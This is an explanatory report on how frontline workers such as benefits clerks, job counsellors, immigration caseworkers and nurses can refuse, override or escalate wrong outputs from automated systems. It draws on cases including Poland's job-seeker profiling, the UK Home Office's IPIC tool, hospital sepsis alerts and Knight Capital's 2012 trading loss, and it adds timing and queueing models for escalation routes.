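# Refusal and Escalation Routes for Frontline Staff Who Work with Automated Systems

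## What are refusal and escalation in an automated workflow?

Refusal and escalation are two ways frontline staff can keep an automated system's wrong output from taking effect. Frontline staff are the nurses, caseworkers, claims handlers, machine operators and content reviewers who carry out, check or deliver what a system produces, but do not manage it or set its rules. Many employers tell them they are allowed to reject an output or pass it to someone senior, but they may not be able to do so on an ordinary working day.

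In a hypothetical case, a clerk in a benefits office opens her queue. Overnight, a matching program compared claimants' declared earnings with tax records and flagged one man for an overpayment. Her screen shows a proposal to suspend his benefit and send him a debt letter. She opens the tax records and sees that the flag is wrong, because his employer changed its name in June and the program counted one job twice.

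She can refuse to send the letter, which means that she does not carry out the system's output and puts nothing in its place. The flag stays on the man's file, and if the software posts unsent letters automatically after five days, her refusal only delays the letter by that long. She can instead override the system by marking the claim "no overpayment" and closing it, which replaces the system's decision with her own in a single case. This settles his claim but doesn't help his workmates at the renamed firm, whose flags are waiting in other clerks' queues. To protect them all at once, somebody has to stop the matching run or the mailing that follows it. A stop halts the whole system or process, so it also delays the claims where the program is right. She can also escalate, which means passing the case, or her worry about the program, to someone inside the organisation with more authority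 or expertise, such as a team leader or the unit that maintains the software. Escalation changes who has to decide about the letter, but does not by itself hold or cancel it.

A sensible clerk would probably both override the man's flag and escalate the fault that caused it. Many offices would let her override the flag but give her no way to escalate the fault.

Whistleblowing, by contrast, means taking the evidence to outsiders, such as a regulator or a journalist, often after the internal route has failed. The right of appeal belongs to the claimant, who can contest the debt once the letter arrives if he understands what has happened to him. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that people do not always know that an automated system has made a decision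 about them. Legislators often fail to distinguish appeal from frontline review. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, surveyed American bills that require a "human in the loop" and found that the phrase may mean a reviewer who hears appeals or a worker who makes the decision from the start. The difference matters considerably to the man with the wrong debt, because only the clerk can act before the letter arrives.

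### On paper and in practice

If an office handbook allows clerks to override any flag, they have that right on paper. The right is practically available if a typical clerk can use it in time, with the tools at hand, and without expecting a penalty for using it in good faith.

The US Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *Ross v. Blake* (2016). Shaidon Blake, a Maryland prisoner, had sued two guards over a beating without filing the standard grievance. Federal law required him to exhaust "such administrative remedies as are available" before suing. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, held that a remedy can be "officially on the books" and still be unavailable because prisoners cannot use it to get relief. This can happen when officials never grant relief, when the rules are so opaque that no ordinary prisoner can follow them, or when administrators thwart prisoners through trickery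 or intimidation. The court papers suggested that some Maryland wardens kept a rubber stamp for dismissing any grievance that overlapped with an internal investigation.

The ruling is about prisons and puts no duty on employers, but its three obstacles apply fairly easily to a workplace such as a benefits office. The clerk also faces a kind of deadline that Blake, who complained after his beating was over, did not, because she has to act before the letter goes out.

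Staff in Poland's employment offices also had authority that was hard to use in practice. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received, and advisers could override it. But according to the EDPS, advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override it, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The EDPS describes staff in this position as "formally involved but functionally unable" to monitor the system.

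### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer such as the clerk can reliably do this, and so be effective, if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much of it a person needs depends on the work. Someone who assembles parts beside a robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants it may be enough to disregard or overwrite a ranking and report the problem to the supplier. Sterz and colleagues do not count "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or interventions in a workplace where nobody takes account of what the overseer does. Epistemic access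 is sufficient knowledge of the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Self-control means that the overseer can choose any available course of action and follow it through. A person who has not slept lacks it, and so does one whose job is so dull that she cannot keep her mind from wandering. Fitting intentions are intentions that suit the role. A racist who supervises the admissions tool and overwrites the high rankings of applicants of colour lacks them, though he meets the other three conditions in full. Each condition comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" vague because different workplaces need different amounts.

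The EDPS adopted the list in 2025 with plainer labels: means to intervene, relevant information, agency, and intentions in line with the oversight role. Three of the labels only reword the original conditions, but "agency" changes the meaning of the one it replaces, self-control. Sterz and colleagues illustrate a lack of self-control with sleep deprivation, drugs, boredom and seizures, which are all states of the person. The EDPS writes about authority and fear. Operators may let an output stand because they fear the consequences of an override, particularly if the system later turns out to have been right, and they can exercise agency only if they do not fear reprisals from their employer.

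The EDPS version is more useful for frontline staff. The clerk is alert, but fear of her manager may stop her from overriding the system. The original scheme has no obvious category for that fear. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from "merely unattractive but real options", and an override that would hurt her appraisal seems to be the second kind. They suggest that people who must file a report after every override may leave wrong outputs uncorrected, but they treat this as damage to the overseer's intentions.

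A written policy can only partly meet the four conditions. It can give the clerk authority over the flag and require the software team to add an override button to her screen, though she can't override the flag until they build the button. It can also require training and give her access to the tax records. But it can't give her enough time to read the records if she needs twenty minutes and her daily target allows six.

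Agency is harder to write into a policy. The policy can promise that nobody will suffer for an override made in good faith, but clerks will judge that promise by what happened to the last colleague who relied on it. Drafters can at least target the pressure not to override. Khan describes a Californian bill on critical infrastructure that would give workers "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. An earlier version would also have prohibited systems and performance metrics that might pressure workers to accept the model's recommendations. That prohibition would have done more for agency than the override authority.

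A policy cannot give people suitable intentions. Sterz and colleagues compared their four conditions with the human-oversight article of the EU's AI Act and found counterparts for three, but little about intentions, since the article deals with what people do. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concludes that designers cannot keep out people with conflicting interests, but that a motivating and satisfying job makes suitable intentions more likely.

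Employers also shape intentions, sometimes for the worse. The EDPS cites a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals, set in hiring and lending. Participants were no more inclined to follow an AI system's fair recommendations than its unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests above fairness. The EDPS also classifies Robodebt, the Australian scheme that issued automated welfare debts, as a failure of intention, because staff could in theory have overridden the debts while management pushed for volume. That classification is open to doubt, because an employee with a quota may want to protect claimants but not dare to, in which case she lacks agency.

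### Noticing an error and acting on it

The clerk in the example noticed the error, but many people would have missed it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output and overlook evidence against it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) uses a definition in which people treat the automated cue as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system did not report it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong output despite evidence against it.

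*Automation*, a 1990s report by Skitka for NASA, describes an early experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights, some with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told the aided students that their gauges were always accurate and that the aid was not. Six of the aid's recommendations contradicted the gauges, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Only one student followed none. Even so, the aided group responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the unaided group, so the result is not a case for removing the aid.

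Lyell and colleagues found a similar result in a study of 120 medical students using a simulated prescribing system. When a false alert warned against a safe medicine, the students left it out in 64.3% of scenarios, compared with 7.4% when there were no alerts. They had a drug reference and had been told to trust it over the alerts.

But students in a simulation have little at stake. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker where experts did tasks that matched their real work. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the rate of automation bias was lower among cadets at the US Military Academy (3.9%) than among the general public (9.0%). A clerk who has read tax records for years would probably check a system's output better than Skitka's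 students did.

A clerk may also see the double-counted job and send the letter anyway. One reason is that correcting the error takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations labelled as AI suggestions and corrected the wrong ones less often when a correction took extra work. Some may have checked less carefully because they knew a correction would take more work, but others presumably saw the error and left it. Another reason is self-doubt. The EDPS notes that operators often feel unqualified to challenge a system that handles complex or specialised data, and the clerk may wonder whether the program draws on a record she cannot see.

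Her decision also determines whose mistake it will be if the decision is wrong. The mistake will be the program's if she sends the letter and the man owes nothing, but hers if she clears him and he did owe the money. Training staff to beware of automation bias may make them more attentive, but it gives little help to a person who has already seen the error and is working out what could happen to her if she says so.

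### Who absorbs the blame

Accepting the system's output is safe for a frontline worker on an ordinary day, but it may expose her to blame once a failure becomes public. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

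One of Elish's two main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because they believed there was too much water in the system. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Yet the clogged pipe where the trouble began had caused problems for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Her other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board after ice blocked its airspeed sensors. American news coverage focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew that this model of sensor could ice up and had begun to replace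 it.

Elish limits her claim to public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. Not every automated system produces a crumple zone. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, blame went to the manufacturer, in part because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. We can learn how the mechanism works from two famous disasters, but not how common it is.

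A right to override that exists only on paper makes this exposure worse for the clerk. Because she was allowed to clear the flag, the wrong letter counts as her decision and carries her user name. Her employer and the newspapers may hold her responsible even if she had no time or means to override. In Sterz and colleagues' account, she would not be responsible, because moral responsibility requires causal power, epistemic access and self-control. People in that position seem to feel the same way. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than overseers who had one.

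The value of the clerk's right therefore depends on her office. She must be able to reach the override, or a person who has it, with the time and information her job allows, and the override must take effect before the letter goes out. It also matters what consequences she faces for using it, especially if she turns out to be wrong about the man, and what the person who receives her report does about the program counting renamed employers twice.

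## Can staff reach the means to refuse?

A worker who thinks an automated output is wrong can reject it only if she knows she is allowed to, can see enough of the case to judge the output, and has a control for rejecting it. Some workplaces also make her ask permission, and many make her write down her reasons. If any of these requirements stops her, she will probably let the output stand, and it will look to her manager as if she agreed with it.

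Most of these barriers appear in two public systems that gave staff an explicit right to refuse. One is Poland's profiling of unemployed people, which the government abandoned in 2019. The other is IPIC, a tool the UK Home Office uses to pick out cases for immigration enforcement.

### How the two systems worked

In *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska reconstructed how the Polish software sorted people into three "assistance profiles". They could do so because an online journal had published a leaked copy of the questionnaire and the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, had won a court case against the labour ministry for access to the algorithm.

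The questionnaire had 24 questions. The software filled in eight from registration data such as age, sex, education and length of unemployment. An employee called a client counsellor interviewed the person and filled in the other sixteen by ticking ready-made answers. Each answer was worth 0 to 8 points, and a higher total meant lower "employability". Up to 22 points put a person in the first profile, 23 to 59 in the second, and 60 to 155, the maximum, in the third.

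Many of the points reflected the designers' opinions about how unemployed people should behave. Someone who registered to receive job offers got 0 points, someone who wanted health insurance got 4, and someone who wanted a pre-retirement benefit got 8. Being a woman added one point. A person who said she had no chance of finding work and that the office should find it for her got 7. If her other answers totalled 55 points, that answer moved her from the second profile to the third.

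She would have lost a lot from the move. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help, including training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs. People in the first could mainly use the job-placement service. Those in the third had no right to regular programmes, only to outsourced services and two special schemes that offices seldom ran. They did keep free health insurance without having to look for work, which some may well have preferred. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, between 2% and 5% of the unemployed were assigned to the first profile, about two thirds to the second and around 30% to the third. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that the restrictions on the third profile may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year.

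There was no procedure for appealing against a profile, so the main safeguard was the counsellor, who could accept or change the profile the software had calculated. Counsellors very rarely made changes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite ministry figures showing that counsellors altered 0.58% of profiles. AlgorithmWatch, also drawing on early statistics, puts the rate at just under 1%.

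The Home Office had to explain its Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator for data protection and freedom of information, in a dispute over what it should disclose. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) reproduces much of the explanation. The tool applies "business rules", which include or exclude people's records according to set conditions and recommend which immigration action a caseworker should consider next. Managers can narrow the list to suit their priorities. A caseworker then accepts a recommendation if the action is appropriate and rejects it otherwise.

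The Home Office insists that IPIC only puts cases in order, and that it makes no recommendation on whether to grant anyone's application or bail. The campaign group Privacy International says in *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, its account of the complaint it filed with the ICO on 18 August 2025, that IPIC's recommendations inform decisions about detention, removal and the denial of services. The two descriptions are compatible, because a tool that determines which file a caseworker opens next, and with what action in mind, can matter a good deal to the person concerned even if it makes no decision about them.

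Rejecting an IPIC recommendation is a refusal, whereas changing a Polish profile was an override.

### Knowing that one may refuse

In the ministry's figures, 49.3% of Polish counsellors had changed a profile at least once. These counsellors knew the option existed, so ignorance can't be the main explanation for a rate of 0.58%. Even so, counsellors seldom used it. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. If a counsellor profiled each of them once and changed profiles at the average rate, she would have made roughly one or two changes in all.

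Counsellors knew less about when to use the override. The ministry's training material told them that they could change the result when they sensed a "discrepancy between the attitude represented by the unemployed" and the person's answers. Policy-makers worried that people would lie to qualify for help, and this guidance presents the override chiefly as a defence against lying. It would have been less useful to a counsellor when a client had answered honestly but the scoring had misclassified him.

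AlgorithmWatch notes that the tool began as advisory, with the final say left to staff, but that the ministry also hoped to make decisions more uniform across almost 350 local offices. These aims were hard to reconcile because every override made decisions a little less uniform. A conscientious counsellor could reasonably have concluded that she had the right to change a profile but that her superiors would rather she didn't.

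The Home Office told the ICO that it encourages staff to reject a recommendation when they think the action is inappropriate, and it cited the IPIC user guides as evidence. Privacy International, which obtained redacted guides and other internal documents, calls the guidance to caseworkers unclear and inconsistent. Both accounts could easily be true, since the same manual could encourage staff to reject recommendations and give muddled instructions on how to review them.

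### Seeing enough to judge the output

To override a profile sensibly, a counsellor had to learn something about the person that the score didn't reflect, and she had very little time to do so. In one short-staffed office described by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, soon after the launch, an interview took about seven minutes and staff processed 60 to 70 people a day. The national average in December 2014 was 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes at most. Some counsellors probably skipped questions when they thought they knew the answer.

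Many offices held the interviews in an open room or one shared with colleagues, although the law required privacy. An unemployed man is unlikely to mention his drinking or his prison record there, and if he doesn't, the counsellor can't correct for it.

The ministry also advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and its ready-made answers from the people they interviewed, again to prevent cheating. Interviewees heard open questions, such as what they were prepared to do to improve their chances of employment. They did not know that the counsellor's list of answers included moving house, working shifts, taking a job without a contract and going abroad, or that she would tick only what they happened to mention, and they couldn't see what she ticked. One man told the researchers that the interview had caught him by surprise and that he didn't know which profile he had, or what the profiles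 were. Interviewees were best placed to notice a wrong answer, but they had no chance to point it out to the counsellor, the only person who could correct the result.

A question about obstacles to finding work offered 22 answers but omitted homelessness and criminal records, which counsellors heard about repeatedly. Conditional answers also caused trouble. A man might agree to commute three hours a day if the pay was good enough, and the counsellor had to decide on the spot whether that counted as readiness.

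Outsiders know much less about what a caseworker using IPIC sees. The request behind the ICO's 2024 decision was for the information a caseworker receives when the tool makes a recommendation. The Home Office first refused, then released some of it with redactions, arguing that people could use the withheld information to keep their cases low on the list. The ICO agreed. The enforcement interest is real, but the redactions prevent anyone outside the Home Office from checking whether a caseworker has enough information to disagree with a recommendation.

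### Having a control on the screen

Both systems passed the most basic test by giving staff something to click. That does not establish what the click could change, which is clearest in a second Home Office tool covered by the same complaint.

Every quarter, officials review each GPS ankle tag worn by someone on immigration bail, and the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT) recommends whether the person should keep it or move to a device that is not fitted to the body. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* cites Home Office figures of more than 1,700 such reviews in an 80-day period of 2023. According to Privacy International, the reviewer can accept or reject the recommendation but has no broader discretion. The tool also generates a "harm score" that sets the minimum time a person must wear the tag before moving to the other device,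 and Privacy International argues that this amounts to a decision with no meaningful human involvement. If that is right, a reviewer who thinks the score is wrong can reject the recommendation but has no way to reject the score itself.

One advantage of IPIC is that accepting a recommendation does not start the action, because a member of staff still has to enter it in the main casework system. The caseworker therefore gets a second chance to stop the action, simply by not entering it. This is better than a benefits office where letters go out automatically. How much it helps depends on whether staff reconsider the recommendation at the second step or just copy it across.

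Polish counsellors had an official control, but they could also influence the profile unofficially through the answers they ticked before the software calculated it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found counsellors doing this with homeless clients, because the list had no answer for homelessness. One chose "too much competition" if she thought a client's only problem was that employers wanted an address, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if he was dirty. Another asked further questions until she found a listed obstacle that applied, such as poor health. A third approach was to make sure homeless clients ended up in the third profile whatever the automated scoring produced.

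A counsellor who steered the answers didn't have to justify an override and left no record of one. This is one reason a low override rate is poor evidence of how much discretion staff use. Steering also let counsellors act on prejudice as easily as on knowledge, and a homeless man whom a counsellor quietly steered into the third profile lost access to most programmes. It hid the fault in the questionnaire from the ministry, because the records listed many people as troubled by competition and none as homeless. When the official control is awkward to use, staff act on some of their disagreement in ways no one can review.

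### Needing someone's permission

Staff may have an override control on screen but not be free to use it. The EDPS says some Polish managers discouraged or banned overrides, which let them withhold a power that national rules gave to counsellors. AlgorithmWatch does not describe bans, but its account of local practice is consistent with this: in many areas the computer was "the ultimate decision-maker", while in others staff treated the profile as one part of a broader diagnosis. Although the software was the same everywhere, a counsellor's power to change a profile depended partly on which town she worked in.

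Hospital rules often require staff to get permission before overriding an automated system. Many hospitals run software that checks patients' records for early signs of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill quickly, and alerts the nurse. *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (Lisa Bannon, *Wall Street Journal*, 2023) describes a sepsis alert for a patient of Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. The patient had leukaemia, which can disturb the white blood cell count much as an infection does, and after 15 years with cancer patients Beebe was sure he was not septic. The protocol called for a blood test. She could override the alert only with a physician's approval, and by her account she risked discipline if she was wrong. She drew the blood, and the alert proved false.

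Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, described a different outcome to *Scientific American*. An elderly woman arrived in the emergency department with very low blood pressure, and an alert flagged her for sepsis. The senior nurse on duty told Hart to give her intravenous fluids quickly, as the protocol required. Hart refused because he had noticed a dialysis catheter, a sign that the patient's kidneys might not be able to clear the extra fluid, which could then collect in her lungs. A physician nearby overheard the argument and ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead.

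Both nurses disagreed with the alert because of something they knew about the patient, and neither could settle the matter alone. Hart could decline to give the fluids, but that would have left a very sick woman untreated unless a physician wrote a different order. A physician was within earshot, so her refusal led to a change of treatment almost at once. Beebe's rule required her to find a physician and persuade him before she could skip the test. A nurse with several other patients may reasonably decide that drawing the blood is quicker. The power to override an alert with a physician's approval can therefore be usable on a ward where physicians are always nearby but nearly useless on a night shift where they aren't.

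Two stories can't support much more than that. They come from different hospitals and involve very different risks. An unnecessary blood test is a smaller harm than fluid in the lungs, and Hart might have drawn the blood too. Beebe's story doesn't show that a physician would have turned her down. She also represented the nurses' union at the hospital, so her account comes from one side of a dispute, though that doesn't make it wrong. Both nurses were right, but a nurse who talks a physician out of a sepsis test and whose patient then dies is much less likely to tell a reporter, so cases like these can't show how often nurses are right when they disagree with an alert.

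The permission rule is defensible when a physician is available to give approval. Missing a case of sepsis is usually far worse than testing someone who doesn't have it, and a physician's second opinion is a simple precaution against a nurse's mistaken confidence. When nobody is free to give approval, the rule in practice requires nurses to obey the alert.

### Having to justify the choice

Polish counsellors had to type a justification for changing the profile the computer had assigned, but not for keeping it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska give this requirement as one reason for the low override rate, because writing took time and the ministry could check every change in the computer system. The system displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it registered all changes of profile.

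Interviews averaged 5.2 minutes, so a justification that took three minutes to type would have used up more than half of the average client's time. AlgorithmWatch gives lack of time to consider decisions in detail as the main reason overrides were rare, along with fear of repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. These reasons are hard to separate, since a written justification takes time and also gives the supervisor something to question.

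Counsellors accepted the computer's result in more than 99 cases out of 100, but they probably did not agree with it that often. In the government's own evaluation, as AlgorithmWatch reports it, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. People can dislike a tool and still find most of its results tolerable, and the steering of answers will have removed some disagreements in advance. Even so, staff would presumably have corrected the results more often if correcting them had been as easy as accepting them.

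The complaint about IPIC alleges the same imbalance. Privacy International says caseworkers must justify rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, which it calls a "design nudge" towards acceptance. Its evidence is Home Office material that it and other organisations obtained, mostly through freedom-of-information requests, and documents from lawyers for the people affected. Privacy International is a party to the dispute, and some of its legal claims are contestable. But there is good reason to believe its account of when caseworkers must give a justification, because this is a factual claim that the Home Office could easily refute if it were false.

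According to the complaint, caseworkers also have more time to revise a rejection than an acceptance. This second imbalance is harder to interpret. Caseworkers might reject more freely if they know they can reverse the decision, but they also have more time to reconsider a rejection than to notice a hasty acceptance. Privacy International sees the imbalance as a further discouragement to scrutiny, which is plausible, though its effect is probably smaller than that of the written reason.

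The Home Office's account to the ICO does not address either point. In that account, given in 2024 before the complaint, the Home Office said that IPIC only provides recommendations, that a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect a migrant, and that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting. The absence of targets matters, because a quota for acceptances would make the right to reject meaningless. But a caseworker with a long list may still prefer the answer that requires no writing. The people who checked annotations in the experiment from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had no quota either, and extra work still put them off.

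Written reasons are still useful. If a caseworker explains why they rejected a recommendation, the people who maintain the business rules can learn that a rule is faulty. They would learn very little from the rejection alone. Reasons also make favouritism easier to detect. Polish policy-makers reasonably complained that the old system left room for arbitrary decisions and for giving the best help to the people who needed it least, because counsellors applied broad legal categories at their own discretion.

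Those arguments apply to acceptances as well. A caseworker can accept a recommendation to pursue somebody for removal just as carelessly as she can reject it, and the person concerned has at least as much interest in her reasons. An employer that wants an accountable record should ask for a reason in both cases, or for a very short one when the worker says no. Asking for a reason only when she disagrees penalizes disagreement, because each rejection takes an extra minute or two of typing and a colleague who accepts everything finishes the list sooner.

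A complaint about the form can't show how often IPIC's caseworkers give way for this reason. Finding out would take counts of acceptances and rejections, and preferably a trial in which some caseworkers had to justify both answers. Privacy International has asked the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing data through IPIC and the EMRT, or at least to bring the processing into line with data protection law. Computer Weekly reported that the commissioner was investigating the claims, but its article describes the complaint and no steps the regulator had taken. As of May 2026, Privacy International's case page, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, listed no decision. In 2024 the ICO accepted the Home Office's description of IPIC, including the claim that staff are free to reject its recommendations, but the ICO was then deciding whether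 the Home Office could keep parts of the user guides secret.

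## How quickly must a refusal or escalation take effect?

A refusal or escalation must take effect before the automated output causes harm. A benefits clerk may have records showing that a debt is wrong and a button to override it. But if her team leader must approve the override and is away until Tuesday, she can't stop a debt letter that goes out on Monday.

### The time condition

After a system produces a wrong output, somebody must notice the error, decide what to do, reach a person who can help, get that person's authority and make the change. The route works only if these steps together take less time than the harm does:

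*notice + decide + reach + authorise + change < time to harm*

Both sides start when the system produces the output. The time to harm ends when the output does something that nobody can easily undo.

Suppose a benefits office's software prepares payments at 2 p.m. and sends them to the bank at 4 p.m. One payment is too low because the software has deducted a debt the claimant does not owe. A clerk notices the error after 40 minutes and spends 20 minutes checking the records. Only the payments manager can approve a change, and he is in a meeting for another 45 minutes. He then takes 5 minutes to approve it, and the IT desk takes 15 to correct the payment. The correction is ready after 125 minutes, 5 minutes after the payment went to the bank. The office can pay the claimant the rest later, but he may need it now for rent.

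I have to invent the figures to make the sum work, but it is easy to see where the time goes.

If the clerk could approve the correction herself, two steps would disappear and the other three would take 75 minutes. Better training might help her notice the error ten minutes sooner, which would also have been barely enough here.

The office also needs the route to be fast enough every time, not just on average. If the steps take 100 minutes on a typical day and 150 when the manager is travelling, the route is too slow whenever he travels.

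A hospital order can leave much less time. Adam Hart, the nurse who refused to give a patient rapid fluids, needed a physician's order for another treatment within minutes. If the nearest physician had taken 20 minutes to answer a page, the patient would have gone untreated for that long. Hart's refusal at least took effect at once, because the fluids could not run until a nurse started them, whereas the clerk's software sends the payment even if she does nothing.

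An automated trading system can do serious harm in seconds, before anyone could call a manager. The firm therefore has to make most of the decisions in advance, by setting limits at which the system stops itself and telling staff when to disconnect it.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because it could not stop its own software in time. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, gives the fullest account. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

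In late July, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers of its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market. A technician missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The eighth server still held old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere in the program and did not retest Power Peg. The new code reused the setting that had switched Power Peg on.

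The first warnings came before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, as the router processed some early orders, an internal system sent 97 automated emails to what the order describes only as "a group of Knight personnel". The emails named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff generally did not review such messages when they arrived, and nobody acted on these. Anyone who understood the first email would have had almost an hour and a half to fix the fault before the market opened, but it may have been hard to understand because it referred to a feature Knight had abandoned nine years earlier.

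When the market opened, the eighth server received 212 customer orders and kept trading on them after filling them. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute over that period.

Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account at the opening. That account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedures for halting the router when it behaved abnormally or for guiding staff through a serious incident. The technology team therefore looked for the fault while the router went on trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers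 too.

Knight's staff noticed the problem early enough to prevent much of the loss. They needed a rule that told them to disconnect the router before diagnosing it. The SEC concluded that the firm should have given its technology staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

The SEC's market access rule, which Knight broke, relies mainly on automatic limits. It requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, or that appear to be errors or duplicates. EU law deals more directly with the kill switch. Delegated Regulation 2017/589, on algorithmic trading, requires investment firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, an ability it calls "kill functionality". Compliance staff must have direct access to it or be able at all times to contact someone who does.

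A kill switch shortens only the last step in the time condition, because somebody still has to notice the fault and decide to press it. At 1,500 trades a second, even an alert technician will be late. Automatic limits can contain the first few minutes of damage, and staff can use the switch to stop whatever the limits miss.

### What happens while an escalation is undecided

Knight's router kept trading while staff investigated. A hold rule determines whether an automated action waits or proceeds while an escalation is undecided. Knight's rule was to proceed, whether or not anyone had chosen it.

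An office can easily adopt "proceed until told otherwise" without writing it down. The benefits software in the original example posts unsent letters after five days. If the unit that reviews escalations usually takes seven days, most disputed letters go out before anyone has looked at the dispute. The delay has the same effect as rejecting the clerk's concern, but the unit's statistics may still show that every escalation received an answer.

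This rule also takes pressure off reviewers to decide quickly, because the letters go out anyway and a delay causes their unit no trouble. If letters were held until a decision, a slow unit would soon have a backlog that a manager would question.

Holding every disputed action has costs too, because it lets any employee delay correct outputs by doubting them. The better default depends on how likely the employee is to be right and on which mistake does more harm. Let *p* be the probability that the output is wrong, *H* the harm if a wrong output takes effect during the wait, and *D* the harm from delaying a correct one. Holding does less expected harm when

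*pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*, or equivalently when *p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*).

If a wrong debt letter does nine times as much harm as briefly delaying a correct one, the office should hold the letter whenever a clerk's objection has more than a 10% chance of being right. An objection from a clerk who has checked the tax records will nearly always meet that threshold. If delaying a correct treatment does nine times as much harm as giving an unnecessary one, the hospital should hold the treatment only when a nurse's objection is more than 90% likely to be right. Nobody can measure these ratios precisely, but a rough guess is often enough to choose a default.

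Holding an automated action is therefore the more dangerous default when the action protects someone and delay is harmful. Examples include treatment for suspected sepsis and the emergency pumps at Three Mile Island, which supplied water the reactor needed. In the benefits office, suspending a whole payment run over one doubtful deduction would leave every claimant without money.

A narrower hold often avoids the choice. The office can pay everyone on time and suspend only the disputed deduction, so the man receives his full benefit while the manager decides. If the debt is real, the office can recover it later. In Hart's case, the physician ordered another treatment, which made it much safer to withhold the first. A hospital that wants nurses to be able to pause an order should therefore make sure someone can quickly provide an alternative.

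If the hold has a time limit and the software releases the letter when the limit expires, the office is back to "proceed until told otherwise", with a somewhat longer delay. Sending the undecided case to a second reviewer instead would keep the letter from going out without a decision.

### How many people must answer

Even a good hold rule depends on having enough people to decide the disputed cases. If an average of twelve escalations arrive each hour and each reviewer clears six, two reviewers will have a queue that grows without limit, even though they can clear twelve an hour.

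This happens because escalations arrive unevenly. The reviewers would have to work every minute to keep up, but they run out of work in quiet periods and can't save the unused time for busy ones. If they start the day with an empty queue, on average about nine escalations will be waiting after eight hours, and the next one to arrive will wait about 50 minutes. A manager who compares the day's totals will see almost as many answers as escalations and may well conclude that two reviewers are enough.

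With three reviewers the queue settles down. The standard model for this situation is the M/M/3 queue, in which the two Ms stand for random arrivals and random review times and the 3 for the number of reviewers. In this example the chance that all three are busy when an escalation arrives is 4/9. Together they can clear 18 an hour while 12 arrive, so the average wait is

(4/9) ÷ (18 − 12) = 0.074 hours, or about 4.4 minutes.

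| Reviewers | Share of time each is busy | Average wait before review | Escalations that wait over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Approaches 100% | Grows without limit | Keeps rising |
| 3 | 67% | 4.4 minutes | About 10% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.9 minutes | About 1% |

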